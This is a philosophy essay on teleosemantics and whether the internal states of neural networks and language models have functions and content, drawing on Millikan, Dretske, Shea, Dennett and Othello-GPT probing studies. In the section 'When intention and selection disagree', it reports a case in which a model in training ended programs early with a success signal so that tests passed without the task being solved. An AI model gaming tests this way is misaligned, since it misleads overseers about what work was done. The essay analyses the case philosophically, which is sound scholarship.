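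A custom can have a function even if nobody designed it or understands why it works. Millikan thinks that handshakes have functions because people repeat them when they go well. Techniques can acquire functions in the same way. Kingsbury describes a gardener who finds, after years of trying different methods, that a certain variety of tomato grows well if she makes the soil more acidic and adds nutrients. Her neighbors might copy everything she does, including planting on Tuesdays. If people go on copying the method because it produces good tomatoes, then treating the soil has the function of producing them. Planting on Tuesdays doesn't have that function because it doesn't help the tomatoes grow, just as thumping isn't the heart's function because it doesn't help circulate blood.

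But not everything people copy has a function of this kind. They may copy a way of dressing because someone they admire dresses that way, and it may spread without being any better than the alternatives. To show that a custom has the function of producing some effect, we have to show that the effect helped to keep the custom going. We have little record of what kept most customs going, so many claims about their functions are partly guesswork.

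Cultural selection also helps explain novel contents. A child who learns the words "traffic light" adopts a way of referring to traffic lights that other people have already found useful. This suggests that we don't each have to build every new content from our own successes and failures, though it doesn't fully explain how the child can *think* about traffic lights.

### What has to be alive

Conditioning requires a learner that tries different actions and changes when they succeed, whereas natural selection requires only things that reproduce. In the examples above, the learner is always an animal, and food counts as success for a rat because rats evolved to need it. But in his account, Dretske mentions only an internal indicator, a movement, and a process that connects them because of what the indicator indicates. He doesn't say that the process has to occur in a living thing.

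Synapse selection takes place in living brains, but functions based on persistence may not require living parts. Garson's 2012 definition referred to a "biological population", while his later definitions refer only to "a population". The theory is still about functions in biology, but the newer wording doesn't exclude populations of nonliving parts. This leaves open whether gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network's weights, makes the network's parts compete in the way the theory requires.

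Cultural selection needs someone or something to copy words and customs and keep using those that work. Until recently, only living things did the copying, although words aren't alive. If all that matters is that success affects what gets copied, a machine could in principle do the copying.

So none of these accounts, as stated, requires the learner to be alive. The main exception is the view that learned functions always derive from the function of the learning mechanism. On that view, the mechanism must already have a function, from evolution or perhaps from a designer, before the learner can acquire any.

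## Functions and content that come from designers

The first can opener had a function before anyone copied it, and would have had that function even if it never opened a can. The obvious explanation is that somebody made it to open cans, since selection among can openers can't explain a function the first one already had. Millikan fits such cases into an etiological theory by deriving the function of a new thing from the function of whatever produced it. She treats new animal signals and new thoughts the same way. But if machines get their functions from their makers, the content of a machine's states may belong to the makers too.

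### A pattern no chameleon has had before

Millikan's chameleon example assumes that chameleons change color to match their surroundings, though Roloff notes that the purpose may be at least partly social signaling. Suppose a chameleon sits on a rug and its skin turns a mixture of green and brown that no chameleon has ever had. There were no earlier copies of this pattern whose effects could give it a function.

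But the mechanism that rearranges the pigment in the chameleon's skin does have a history. Selection favored it for making the skin match whatever the animal was sitting on. Millikan calls this a relational proper function, because the mechanism is supposed to produce something that bears a certain relation to something else. On the rug, it is therefore supposed to produce that particular mixture of green and brown, which is its adapted proper function. The resulting pattern has a derived proper function, which is to hide the chameleon from predators.

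A product gets a function in this way only if the producer achieves some further effect by making it. The chameleon's mechanism hides the animal by making a pattern that matches the rug, so the pattern has the function of hiding the animal. Suppose the same mechanism also darkens the skin on cold mornings to absorb heat. Warming the animal isn't a function of the green and brown pattern, because the mechanism doesn't warm the animal by making that pattern.

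The producer must also have made the product in roughly the way it did on the past occasions that explain the producer's own function. The word "roughly" allows for failures. If a fault turns a chameleon bright red on a green leaf, its color is still supposed to hide it. Millikan doesn't say how far the process can depart from the usual one before the product has no function.

### From the maker's intention to the tool

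The same reasoning applies to tools. Suppose Ana wants apples she can't reach, so she ties a tin can to a pole. Her intention has the function of getting the apples down by leading her to make a suitable tool. The tool therefore has the derived function of getting apples down, and it keeps that function even if the can falls off.

Ana's intention gets its function in a similar way. Whatever mechanism forms our intentions presumably evolved to produce ones that serve what we want at the time, so its function is relational. The picker's function therefore depends on Ana's intention, but on Millikan's theory it ultimately comes from natural selection. If Swampman made an identical picker on his first day, it would have no function, because his intentions would have no function to pass on.

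If Ana's neighbors copy the picker because it works, later pickers also have a direct proper function, as hearts do. Roloff thinks hammers and pens have this kind of function, since they are always supposed to do the same thing. A blood pressure gauge has a relational function, because the reading it is supposed to give depends on the patient.

### Why neural selection can't replace derived functions

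Garson considers derived functions cumbersome, and his own theory gives functions to synapses that persist because of their effects. He complains that Millikan's theory denies direct functions to things that aren't copies, then gives them functions of a lesser kind. He also doubts that derived functions can explain many new contents, since a bee can signal a new place by changing the angle of its dance, but no change of angle would produce a signal about communism.

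Roloff replies that derived functions add nothing to the theory. If selection favored the chameleon's mechanism for matching surfaces, then the mechanism is supposed to turn the animal green on a green leaf, and the green color is supposed to hide it. Calling these functions "adapted" and "derived" just describes the relational function together with the circumstances. Garson's theory needs the same distinctions, since some things will persist because they produce a match with their surroundings.

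Roloff also points out that selection among synapses gives functions only to things that have gone through it. This seems the best part of the defense. A bee colony doesn't try out several dances for the same flowers over many rounds and keep the most useful one, and you can form a belief at a glance, act on it once and forget it. If such dances and beliefs have functions, they must get them from whatever produced them.

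As for communism, Roloff thinks the limitation applies to bees, whose dances are only ever about where food is, and not to us. Our concept-forming mechanisms may have the function of producing a concept of whatever we have just encountered, so that we can collect information about it. When someone first hears about democracy, the resulting concept would have the function of storing information about it. This explains how a concept can have a new function, but it explains less well what makes that function definite. A person who hears about democracy also hears about voting and about a particular government, and something has to determine which of these the concept is for.

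Roloff also disputes Garson and Papineau's claim that behavior reinforced by cocaine has the function of getting cocaine and no derived function. The dopamine that cocaine releases strengthens synapses in the usual way, and only the cause of its release is abnormal. The learning mechanism isn't broken, just as a coffee machine with no coffee in it isn't broken. Roloff concludes that the strengthened synapses still have derived functions. That seems right, but it doesn't settle what those functions are. If the mechanism is supposed to strengthen behavior that gets useful things such as food, then the drug user's behavior is presumably also supposed to get something useful, which it fails to do.

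### The argument that machines only borrow their content

Dennett (1990), in *Evolution, error, and intentionality*, recalls proposing to Jerry Fodor that they discuss a simple case of misrepresentation, a vending machine that accepts a slug. Fodor replied at once that the case was irrelevant, because artifacts have only derived intentionality. This view, which John Searle also holds, is often defended as follows:

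1. A machine's function depends on its designers' intentions.
2. The content of its states depends on its function.
3. So the content really belongs to the designers.

The first premise is plausible for simple machines. Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, argues that the fact that someone designed a corkscrew to open wine bottles is enough to explain why it has that function. But designers' intentions don't always determine what a machine is supposed to do. The vending machine that moved to Panama still had its American model name stamped on it, yet its new owners' intentions determined which coins it was a mistake to accept.

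The premise is less plausible for the parts of a trained neural network. Engineers choose what the network is trained on and what earns a reward, but they don't choose its inner states and may not know what those states do. On Millikan's theory, the states could still have derived functions if the training procedure was supposed to achieve something by producing them. Design can also involve a kind of selection, since engineers often try several versions and keep the one that works. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, suggest that language models arguably undergo selection at least as much as other artifacts do. If so, an artifact's function may depend partly on what worked, and not just on what its makers intended.

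Shea's theory shows that the second premise is incomplete. Shea accepts deliberate design, alongside natural selection and learning, as something that can give a system an outcome it is supposed to achieve. Design functions can't ground original content, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes, but a theory can allow them if it first explains the designers' own thoughts in some other way.

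Suppose engineers, rather than learning, had set the target of Shea's track device to the charger's position. Reaching the charger would then be a design function. But the register r would still represent the device's own position, because the device uses r's correlation with that position to reach the charger. This would be true even if the engineers had wrongly written in the manual that r measures battery charge. So on Shea's theory, design can determine what counts as success without by itself determining what each state represents.

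This also casts doubt on the conclusion. A red octagon means stop only because people treat it that way, whereas r would go on guiding the device to its charger even if everyone forgot why it was built. The device wouldn't exist without the engineers, but this kind of dependence isn't enough to make content derived. Nanay's shirt is white partly because he avoided dripping coffee on it that morning, but nobody would call its whiteness derived.

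Nanay thinks computers are different, because a programmer's work is enough to explain the content of a computer's states. That may be true of a program in which someone chose what every variable stands for. It isn't true of r in the example with the wrong manual, and it is even less plausible for a network whose inner states nobody chose. The clearest thing such machines get from their designers is a goal. The content of their states is derived to the extent that it depends on that goal, but it isn't simply a copy of the designers' thoughts.

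### Dennett's robot and its sleeping owner

Dennett doesn't try to show that machines have original content. He argues that if their content is derived, so is ours.

Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to sleep in a capsule until then. The capsule will need energy and protection for hundreds of years, and you can't count on anyone to provide them. So you build a robot to carry the capsule around and look after it. Since you can't foresee what the robot will face, it has to find its own energy, recognize dangers, deal with other people's robots and make its own plans, which may come to have little to do with you. According to the argument about borrowed content, what the robot's states represent still depends on your purposes, even though you are asleep and know nothing about the world it deals with.

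Dennett says we are in the same position as the robot. The biologist Richard Dawkins described organisms as "survival machines" for their genes, because natural selection built bodies that tend to preserve the genes inside them. If the robot's content is derived because you built it for your own survival, then our content is derived from natural selection. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) was surprised that philosophers dismissed this comparison, since biologists agree that our bodies come from a process that primarily tracks the "interests" of genes.

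But genes don't literally have interests. The robot's states might get their content from your desire to reach the twenty-fifth century. One can reply that natural selection has no content to pass on, because it doesn't want or intend anything.

Dennett's answer was that natural selection has a real intentionality of its own, which is hard to notice because it works so slowly and on such a large scale. He thinks we can fully understand selection only from the intentional stance, treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, objects that the supposed beliefs explain nothing, because "Mother Nature" simply does what she "desires". This seems right. We need a false belief to explain why a man who wants an apple walks to a pear tree, but we never have to explain the evolution of an organ by saying that natural selection was misinformed.

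Nanay rejects Dennett's comparison for a different reason, and doesn't think it matters that natural selection has no plans. When someone designs a corkscrew, the function belongs to the corkscrew they designed. But your heart's function depends on selection among *other* hearts, and Nanay thinks we can't count yours as the same type of thing as those without circularity. This is an earlier version of Nanay's objection to the etiological theory, and it can be answered the same way, because biologists can match organs by how they develop.

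So Dennett hasn't shown that our content is derived. But the robot still counts against the view that machines can only borrow content. If we discovered that engineers from another planet had designed the first living cells for some purpose of their own, it would be absurd to conclude that our thoughts get their content from those engineers. Natural selection and learning have since given our inner states functions that don't depend on what the engineers wanted. The robot's states might acquire such functions too. If the robot learned over many years that a certain rumble comes before a rockfall, the inner state triggered by the rumble would get its content from the robot's own experience, even though you built the robot and knew nothing about rockfalls.

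Dennett came close to this view in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), where he argues that the robot's meanings would be exactly as real as ours, because people and robots can both go beyond the purposes that produced them. Dretske, as Dennett describes him, thinks that only an individual's own past dealings with its environment can give it real content, so the robot would have none when it left the workshop. Dennett regards a history of learning as an important symptom of content but not a strict requirement. He cares more about whether the robot can respond well to new situations. That depends on what the robot is like now, so Swampman would presumably have content too.

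Dennett also denies that there is always a fact about what something is for. He imagines a tribe that uses the word "glug" for an explosive gas in its marshes. All the glug they have encountered has been methane. One day they come across acetylene and call it glug too. Dennett doubts that anything about them determines whether this is a mistake, because their past use fits *methane* and *gaseous hydrocarbon* equally well. A machine's history can be easier to interpret, since we may know both what its designers wanted and what its training rewarded, but it is difficult when these differ.

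### When intention and selection disagree

OpenAI described such a case in March 2025, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. During training, a model wrote code for programming tasks and earned a reward if the code passed automatic tests. The engineers wanted the model to learn to solve the tasks, but it learned to exploit a flaw in the setup that let it end the program before all the tests had run, with the signal that normally means success.

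Suppose, for the sake of argument, that training is the kind of process that can confer functions. The theories then disagree about what ending the program early is for:

| Theory | Where the function comes from | What ending the program early is for |
|---|---|---|
| Millikan | The purpose of the training procedure | Solving the task, which it fails to do |
| Garson | The effect that made the behavior persist | Getting the run counted as a pass |
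| Dretske | A reward for acting on what an inner state indicates | Getting the reward; the state's function is to indicate that an early exit is possible |
| Shea | Learning or design | Getting a pass, through learning, although the model's design function is to solve the task |
| Nanay; Piccinini | The goals of the people who use the model | Nothing, because it doesn't help them |
| Dennett | The best interpretation of the machine | Possibly nothing definite, if two interpretations fit equally well |

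Some of these verdicts are extrapolations. Garson's theory, for example, requires competition within a population. Millikan's verdict depends on treating this case like the cocaine case. The training procedure strengthened whatever earned a reward, as it was supposed to, but the reward came from a flaw in the setup, just as the drug user's dopamine comes from cocaine instead of food. If the engineers built the procedure to produce working code by rewarding the model, whatever the procedure strengthened has the derived function of helping to produce working code. Someone who prefers Garson's account will say the behavior's function is to do whatever actually kept it going.

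The source of a state's function also affects its content. Suppose the model has an inner state that occurs whenever it is about to finish. In 100 runs, it submits working code 90 times and ends the program early 10 times, and all 100 runs earn a reward. If the state's function comes from the engineers' intention, the state may mean *this code works*, which is false in 10 runs. If the function comes from what training rewarded, the state more plausibly means *this run will pass*, which is true in all 100.

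The second content seems to explain the model's behavior better. The engineers' intention affected which states survived only through the rewards they set up, and those rewards were the same for each of the 100 runs. The second content also correctly leads us to expect that the model will end a program early again if it gets the chance. The first content, unlike the second, reflects what the engineers hoped for, since nobody wanted a model that was good at passing tests without solving the tasks. It also explains why they would call the behavior a failure and try to fix the tests.

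## Whether training a neural network confers functions

The example of the model that learned to end its programs early depends on the assumption that training can confer functions, which isn't obvious. Like natural selection, training favors success, but it mostly changes a network's parts instead of keeping some and discarding others. A network with only two weights is enough to show the difference.

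### What gradient descent does

A network's output depends on its input and its weights. During training, a quantity called the loss measures how far the output is from the right one. For each weight, gradient descent calculates the slope of the loss, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly and the others stayed the same. It then moves the weight in the direction that reduces the loss:

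new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the loss

The learning rate is a number that engineers choose to control the size of the steps.

Suppose a small network has to learn what Garson and Papineau's rat learned, that red things are edible and blue things are not. Its first input, x1, is 1 for red things and 0 for blue ones, and its second input, x2, is the reverse. Its output is w1x1 + w2x2, and the target is 1 for red and 0 for blue. The loss is half the squared difference between output and target, so its slope with respect to each weight is (output − target) × that weight's input. Both weights start at 0.5, and the learning rate is 0.5.

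When the network first meets a red thing, its output is 0.5, which is too low. The slope for w1 is (0.5 − 1) × 1 = −0.5, so w1 rises by 0.25. The slope for w2 is zero, because x2 is zero, so w2 stays where it is. A blue thing has the opposite effect, lowering w2 and leaving w1 alone. Each visit halves the remaining error:

| Visits to each color | w1 (red) | w2 (blue) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
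| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.9375 | 0.0625 |

Large networks learn in the same way, though the calculation traces the error back through many layers. Butlin's *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) describes AlexNet, a network that sorts images into 1,000 categories. AlexNet assigns a probability to each category, and the training procedure compares these probabilities with the correct label and adjusts the weights. Pre-training a language model works in much the same way, with the next token of the text as the correct label.

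### Whether anything was selected

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue that training is a kind of artificial selection. Weight configurations that reduce the loss are more likely to remain, just as traits that increase fitness are, so a configuration's function is what it does to reduce the loss. They don't think it matters that mutations are random while gradient descent changes weights in the direction of lower loss, because both processes provide a goal and a difference between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

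The comparison doesn't quite fit the example. Training never kept a value of w1 because it did well. It replaced 0.5 with 0.75, and 0.75 with 0.875, even though each was better than the one before. The network had also never used the final value, 0.9375, before training adopted it. The etiological theory explains why a thing is there by what earlier things of its kind *did*, but gradient descent seems to select each new value for what it *would* do. This difference is more serious than the one between random and directed changes.

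One could reply that the function belongs to the connection, not to its exact strength. From the start, the connection from the red input raised the output in response to anything red, and it grew stronger because doing so reduced the error. So what the connection did in training helps explain why the network now has a strong connection there.

This reply doesn't cover every first step. If w1 had started at 0, the connection would have had no effect on the output, yet the first visit would still have raised w1 to 0.5. But the etiological theory doesn't use the effects of a trait, such as zebras' stripes, to explain its first appearance either.

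At least while training continues, the connection's effects do help explain why it is still there, since it survives partly because it is still useful. If red things became inedible, the target for red would change to 0, and three more visits would reduce w1 from 0.9375 to about 0.12. Butlin notes that DQN, a network that learned to play Atari video games from changes in the score, similarly lost the ability to play one game when engineers trained it on another.

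Shea holds that learning from feedback can confer functions because it stabilizes features of a system, meaning that they persist because of their effects. According to Butlin, Shea doesn't extend this to everything that persists because of its effects. A leak in a gas hose, for example, may last because the fumes overcome whoever comes to fix it, but poisoning people is not the leak's function. Shea therefore lists natural selection and learning from feedback as separate sources of functions, because both build complex systems in nature that achieve outcomes robustly. This list excludes the leak, though it is less satisfying than a single principle would be.

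Stabilization also supports the distinctions that a theory of function needs. The red connection warms the computer chip, but the slope doesn't depend on that heat, so warming the chip isn't the connection's function. If a damaged file changes w1 to 0.1, the connection is still supposed to raise the output for red things, but now does it badly. Training doesn't give everything a function. A third weight, attached to an input that was always 0, would keep its random starting value however long training lasted, and nothing it did would explain why it was there.

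The network still doesn't meet the stricter requirements of some theories. Nothing in it reproduces, because when w1 changes from 0.5 to 0.75 it remains the same connection rather than producing a descendant. Garson doesn't require reproduction, but he does require a population whose members affect one another through shared resources. The two weights don't affect each other this way, since w1 would have reached 0.9375 even if the network had never been shown anything blue. The same difficulty arose for the rat's synapses.

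In larger networks, connections often do affect one another. Suppose the red signal reaches the output through two connections that both start at 0. On the first visit, the output is 0 and each connection rises to 0.5. Together they now produce the right output, so neither changes again. Either one alone would have kept rising toward 1. We could describe the error as a shared resource, since each connection removed some of the error that would have made the other grow. But it is hard to believe that a connection needs a competing connection to get a function, since it has the same kind of effect and grows for the same reason without one.

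### Calculated trials and real ones

Some engineers train networks with evolutionary algorithms, which clearly involve selection. The algorithm tests many networks with random weights, discards the worst, copies the best with small random changes and repeats the process. Suppose it produces a network with weights of 0.9375 and 0.0625. According to the traditional etiological theory, this network's connections have functions because they descend from connections that succeeded. The theory implies that the connections in an identical network trained by gradient descent lack such functions.

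This result is awkward because we can turn gradient descent into a series of real trials without changing what it produces. When w1 is 0.5, the loss for a red thing is 0.125. Instead of calculating the slope, we could test two copies of the network, one with w1 at 0.51 and one with w1 at 0.49. Their losses are 0.12005 and 0.13005. The difference in loss, −0.01, divided by the difference in weight, 0.02, is −0.5. This is the same slope that the formula gave, so w1 would take the same steps to 0.9375. But training would now involve testing actual variants, and the better one would determine the direction of each step.

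The slope is therefore a quick way to find out what trials would have shown. This supports Goldstein and Levinstein's view that the directedness of training doesn't matter, since it would be odd if a network's states had content when engineers used trials but not when they used the slope.

A defender of the traditional theory can accept this, since Millikan accepts that exact duplicates can differ in their functions. But the defender then has to say what the real trials contribute, because the history of the connection that gradient descent stabilized also explains why the connection is there and how it can fail.

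### Rewarding whole answers

Reinforcement learning is closer to selection because it involves real trials. In one common form, a language model produces several answers to the same question, a person or program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Suppose a model gives three answers with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent, and only the third is correct. If training raises the third to 40 percent, the combined probability of the other two must fall from 80 to 60 percent. Ways of answering compete for a fixed total probability, which comes close to meeting the population requirement.

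Garson gives the example of an infant who learns that a piercing cry attracts its father better than a softer one. The infant's disposition to cry piercingly outlasts its alternatives because of this effect, and Garson thinks this is enough to give the disposition a function. The model's disposition to give the third answer seems to have a function for the same reason.

Training may involve copying in Millikan's sense, which requires later items to have certain features because earlier ones had them. If a successful answer had begun with a worked example, training would have made later answers more likely to begin with one.

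Training of this kind tests answers rather than inner states, and it usually still adjusts the weights by gradient descent. This isn't a good reason to deny that the inner states acquire functions, because natural selection also favors whole animals rather than testing hearts separately. A heart has the function of pumping because pumping contributed to the success of the animals that had hearts.

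Butlin thinks reinforcement learning can also give the whole system goals. AlexNet gets feedback only on the current image, and its answer doesn't affect which image comes next. DQN's actions affect the inputs it gets next, and it can learn to take actions that earn points only later. Suppose that opening a door scores no points but leads to a room where DQN estimates it will score 10. If DQN counts future points at 90 percent of their value and its estimate for opening the door was 0, that estimate was too low by 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Training raises the estimate, so DQN becomes more likely to open the door because of what opening it leads to.

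On Butlin's account, a language model that has only been pre-trained has no goals, because its outputs during pre-training don't affect its later inputs. A network that learned to play Atari games by imitating DQN would have no goals either, even if it made the same moves as DQN. But parts of both could have functions. Teleosemantics requires only functions for representation, so a state in AlexNet that occurs in response to pandas could represent something even though AlexNet has no goals.

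### Choosing and copying models

Developers may also train several models from different random starting weights, test them all and release the best. This is selection among whole models. It helps to explain why the released model has a particular inner state only if some of the rejected models lacked that state or had a worse version of it. If 20 models all develop a state that occurs in response to French text, the developers' choice can't explain why the released model has it. Schwartz raised the same problem about hearts that have stopped varying.

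After a model is released, many computers may run copies of it. The copies meet Millikan's definition of copying, since if the original's weights had been different, theirs would have differed in the same way. A copy that has never run can therefore have functions, just as a baby's lungs have one before the first breath. If people keep copying a model because it works well, it also undergoes selection of the traditional kind.

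Coelho Mollo and Millière apply similar reasoning to Flamingo and LLaVA, which process images as well as text. Their builders took a trained language model, left its weights unchanged and trained a connection between it and a network that processes images. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that if the language model's states were already about things in the world, the new system inherits that property. That seems right, because the reused parts still do what training shaped them to do, though the new connection has to get its function from its own training.

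The five processes compare as follows:

| Process | Does it try out variants? | Does it copy anything? | Do the variants compete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent toward given answers | No | No | Only when connections share an error |
| Rewarding sampled answers | Yes | Arguably | Yes, for probability |
| Evolutionary algorithm | Yes | Yes | Yes, for places in the next round |
| Choosing among trained models | Yes | Only if people copy the winner | Yes, for release |
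| Copying one finished model | No | Yes | No |

Many language models go through several of these, so a state that gets no function from one process may get it from another.

### The right weights by chance

A copied model is new, but its weights have a history. Coelho Mollo and Millière also imagine a model, Swamp LLM, whose weights have no history. Engineers give an untrained language model random starting weights that, by an extraordinary coincidence, exactly match those of a fully trained model. The two models will respond to any question in the same way.

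Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that only the trained model's states are about the world. When Swamp LLM first appears, nothing in the world has helped cause its weights, so its states carry no information about the world. Neither selection nor learning has shaped those states, so they have no functions, and nothing makes some of Swamp LLM's outputs successes and others failures. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare it to ants that happen to trace words in the sand.

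The second reason is stronger, because the first may no longer apply once somebody uses the model. If a user types in a true report of a fire, Swamp LLM's states will vary with the report's content, just as the trained model's do. But correlation alone doesn't determine what counts as an error, and Coelho Mollo and Millière rely on history for that.

The coincidence is less improbable in a small network. If each of two weights can take 10,000 equally likely values, one random start in 100 million will have weights of exactly 0.9375 and 0.0625, and a computer could soon find one. But a swamp network can't have been selected for what it does, so a network would not qualify if engineers drew random weights until they found one that worked and kept it for that reason.

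A thing is "optimized" in the historical sense if some process produced or kept it because of what it does. It is optimized in the structural sense if we can predict it well by supposing that it serves a purpose, however it came about. A trained model is optimized in both senses, but Swamp LLM, an identical model that arose by chance, is optimized only in the structural sense.

Someone who bases content on structural optimization can say that Swamp LLM's states have content immediately. But other accidents may then have content too. Somewhere in the universe, drifting gas particles may briefly form the pattern "1+1=2", which looks as well suited to stating a truth as the same marks in a textbook. One could exclude the gas by requiring a system that produces and uses representations, which Swamp LLM has and the gas doesn't. However, this gives up the idea that a thing's function explains why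 it is there, since Swamp LLM's weights are there by luck.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes another account of functions that doesn't require a training history. It argues that a system has the function of doing whatever people design, deploy or use it to do, and that its parts have the function of doing whatever contributes to this, even if those people don't know about the parts. For example, Roman concrete lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know about these plates, but on this view the minerals had the function of forming them, because doing so made the concrete do what the Romans wanted.

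If people started using Swamp LLM to answer factual questions, its states would therefore acquire functions without any training. The proposal also fits the aims of researchers who study the insides of models, since they usually want to explain how a model performs its present tasks, whatever its training rewarded. But if users' purposes help determine what a state is about, its content seems at least partly derived. The content might also change when the same model switched from answering questions to writing fiction, as the vending machine's did when it was moved to Panama.

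### How soon training would make a difference

Coelho Mollo and Millière think even brief further training would begin to give Swamp LLM's states functions. Landau and Keren report Shea's similar view that Swampman's states can acquire content once he starts to learn from feedback.

Even a little training can matter for weights that chance has already set, because it tests the whole connection and not just the part it changes. If a two-weight swamp network starts with w1 at 0.9375, one visit to a red thing raises w1 to about 0.97, so nearly all its strength is still due to luck. But if w1 had started at 0.1, the same visit would have raised it much more, to 0.55.

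If the weights happen to be exactly 1 and 0, the network makes no errors, and training on the same examples will never change it. Butlin describes training as preserving weights that have the right effects as well as modifying those that have the wrong ones. If so, these weights can acquire functions without changing, because training would have altered them if they had worked badly. Selection can likewise maintain a trait that is already universal.

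But feedback tests only what affects the output. If the network is shown only red things, training never tests w2, so w2 acquires no function. An afternoon of training on medical questions might give functions to many of Swamp LLM's states, but not to states that affect its output only when it plays chess. There needn't be a single moment when the model as a whole goes from having no content to having some.

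In Coelho Mollo and Millière's other case, Lucky Pre-Training, a model goes through pre-training only and by chance ends up with exactly the weights of a model that has also had post-training. They conclude that its states can be about the world only to the extent that pre-training alone can make them so, which they think happens in some limited domains.

Unlike Swamp LLM's states, these states may still have a function, such as helping to predict text. Suppose developers give the lucky model the post-training it missed, and its weights don't change because its outputs need no correction. By the same reasoning as before, the training could still give some of its states new functions, and perhaps new contents.

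## What the internal states of a language model represent

A language model's activations are the patterns of numbers that arise inside the network as it processes a text. Even if training gives these states functions, they may be about nothing except words, because the next token is the only thing the model can get right or wrong during pre-training. Goldstein and Levinstein think that activations can refer to objects in the world and have truth conditions. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, uses teleosemantics to argue against this view. It concludes that a pre-trained model's states represent co-occurrence statistics (which words tend to appear together) and that post-training redirects them toward human beliefs.

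### Words, beliefs and the capital of Poland

What people write, what they believe and what is true usually agree, so the differences are easy to overlook. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, illustrates one of them with a hypothetical case in which Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków. Hardly anyone hears about the move, and nobody retrains a model that completes "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw". The model's answer is now wrong if its task is to identify capitals, but still right if its task is to predict text, because people go on writing "Warsaw".

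To separate text from belief, we can imagine a running joke that leads people to write "Radom" after those words, although everyone knows that the capital is Warsaw. The table shows when the state behind the model's answer "Warsaw" would be true, depending on its content:

| Situation | "Warsaw" is the likely next word | People think Warsaw is the capital | Warsaw is the capital |
|---|---|---|---|
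| Today | True | True | True |
| The capital has moved, but few people know | True | True | False |
| People write "Radom" as a joke | False | True | True |

Until we know which column gives the state's content, we can't say whether the model is mistaken about Poland in the second case.

### Information, and selection for carrying it

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some states of language models are about the world. On their account, such a state must carry information about something in the world, and selection or learning must have favored it because it carried that information.

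Text can satisfy the first condition indirectly. Fires affect people, people write about fires, and training on their writing affects the weights. Our own knowledge of quarks and ancient cities depends on such long chains. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, accepts this point but rejects the conclusion. Williams is more doubtful, because people often write about fires that are past, absent or fictional, so the word "fire" is a poor sign that anything is burning. But text may still carry information about what fires are generally like.

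The second condition allows for error. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue on an online forum, gives the example of a network whose activation pattern for horses sometimes occurs when it shouldn't.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument is that post-training can give a model's internal states world-involving functions, whose success depends on facts outside the text that the model processes. If judges compare pairs of answers and always prefer the one with fewer falsehoods, training makes the preferred answers more likely. It also strengthens states that carry information about the facts, because those states help the model give true answers. A model can have such states and still make many mistakes. Real judges also reward answers for being helpful and harmless, and these standards arguably involve the world too, because advice is helpful only if it works.

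Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument from pre-training is more tentative. Because each situation can be described in many ways, a model needs less capacity to work out the situation and predict the text from that than to memorize which words follow each description. Training therefore tends to favor states that track the situation, at least where the text depends on it closely. They expect this to happen only in limited domains.

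They also suggest that a model can acquire a world-involving function while it responds to a prompt. In one experiment, Patel and Pavlick gave a model some color words with their numerical codes and asked it for the codes of other colors. The weights don't change during such a task, and the activations occur once and disappear, so they have no history of being retained because they worked. If they have a function, it seems more likely to be a derived one, like that of a new pattern on a chameleon's skin. A derived function would depend on the functions that earlier training had given the model's mechanisms.

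Even if pre-training rewards only the prediction of text, a model's internal states could have the function of tracking the world, because the parts of a system can have different functions from the whole. A state could have the function of tracking capitals because tracking capitals helped the model predict text, just as hearts get their function from what they did for whole animals. Williams imagines a model that has to write in the style of someone with a poor knowledge of geography. It might start with the true capital and then adjust its answer away from the truth. So *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* would need a further argument, beyond its claim that pre-training rewards only the prediction of words, to show that the inner states represent only statistics about words.

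### A model that learned Othello

The best evidence that tracking a situation can help a model predict text comes from Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing discs on 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and trapped discs change color.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to continue transcripts of Othello games. A transcript lists only the squares where the players put their discs, so the model's vocabulary had 60 words, one for each square that is empty at the start. Nobody gave the model the rules or any description of the board.

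Li and colleagues trained one version of the model on about 140,000 championship games and another on 20 million games that a program had generated by making random legal moves. The move that the model rated most likely was illegal 5.17 percent of the time in the first version and 0.01 percent in the second, compared with 93.29 percent before training. They also trained a version after leaving out every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate on sequences it had never seen was only 0.02 percent, so it can't simply have memorized transcripts.

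They then looked for the board inside the model by training probes, small separate networks that take the model's activations and predict whether each square is empty, black or white. The best probes misclassified 1.7 percent of the squares, compared with 26.2 percent when the activations came from an untrained model. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that much simpler probes worked well if they distinguished the current player's discs from the opponent's instead of black from white. These probes classified up to 99.6 percent of the squares correctly, compared with only 75 percent for simple probes for black and white.

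An accurate probe shows that the activations carry information about the board, but not that the model uses it. Li and colleagues therefore altered the activations until the probe reported a board that differed in one square. They then checked whether the model's predictions suited the altered board. If ten moves would be legal there, they took the model's ten most likely moves and counted each illegal move among them, and each legal move missing from them, as an error. Nanda and colleagues ran the same kind of test by a simpler method, adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations at each layer. The table gives the average number of errors per case, always judged by the altered board:

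| Change to the board | Activations left alone | Activations altered |
|---|---|---|
| One disc changed, position reachable in play (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| One disc changed, position unreachable in play (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| One disc changed by addition (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| One disc erased by addition (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

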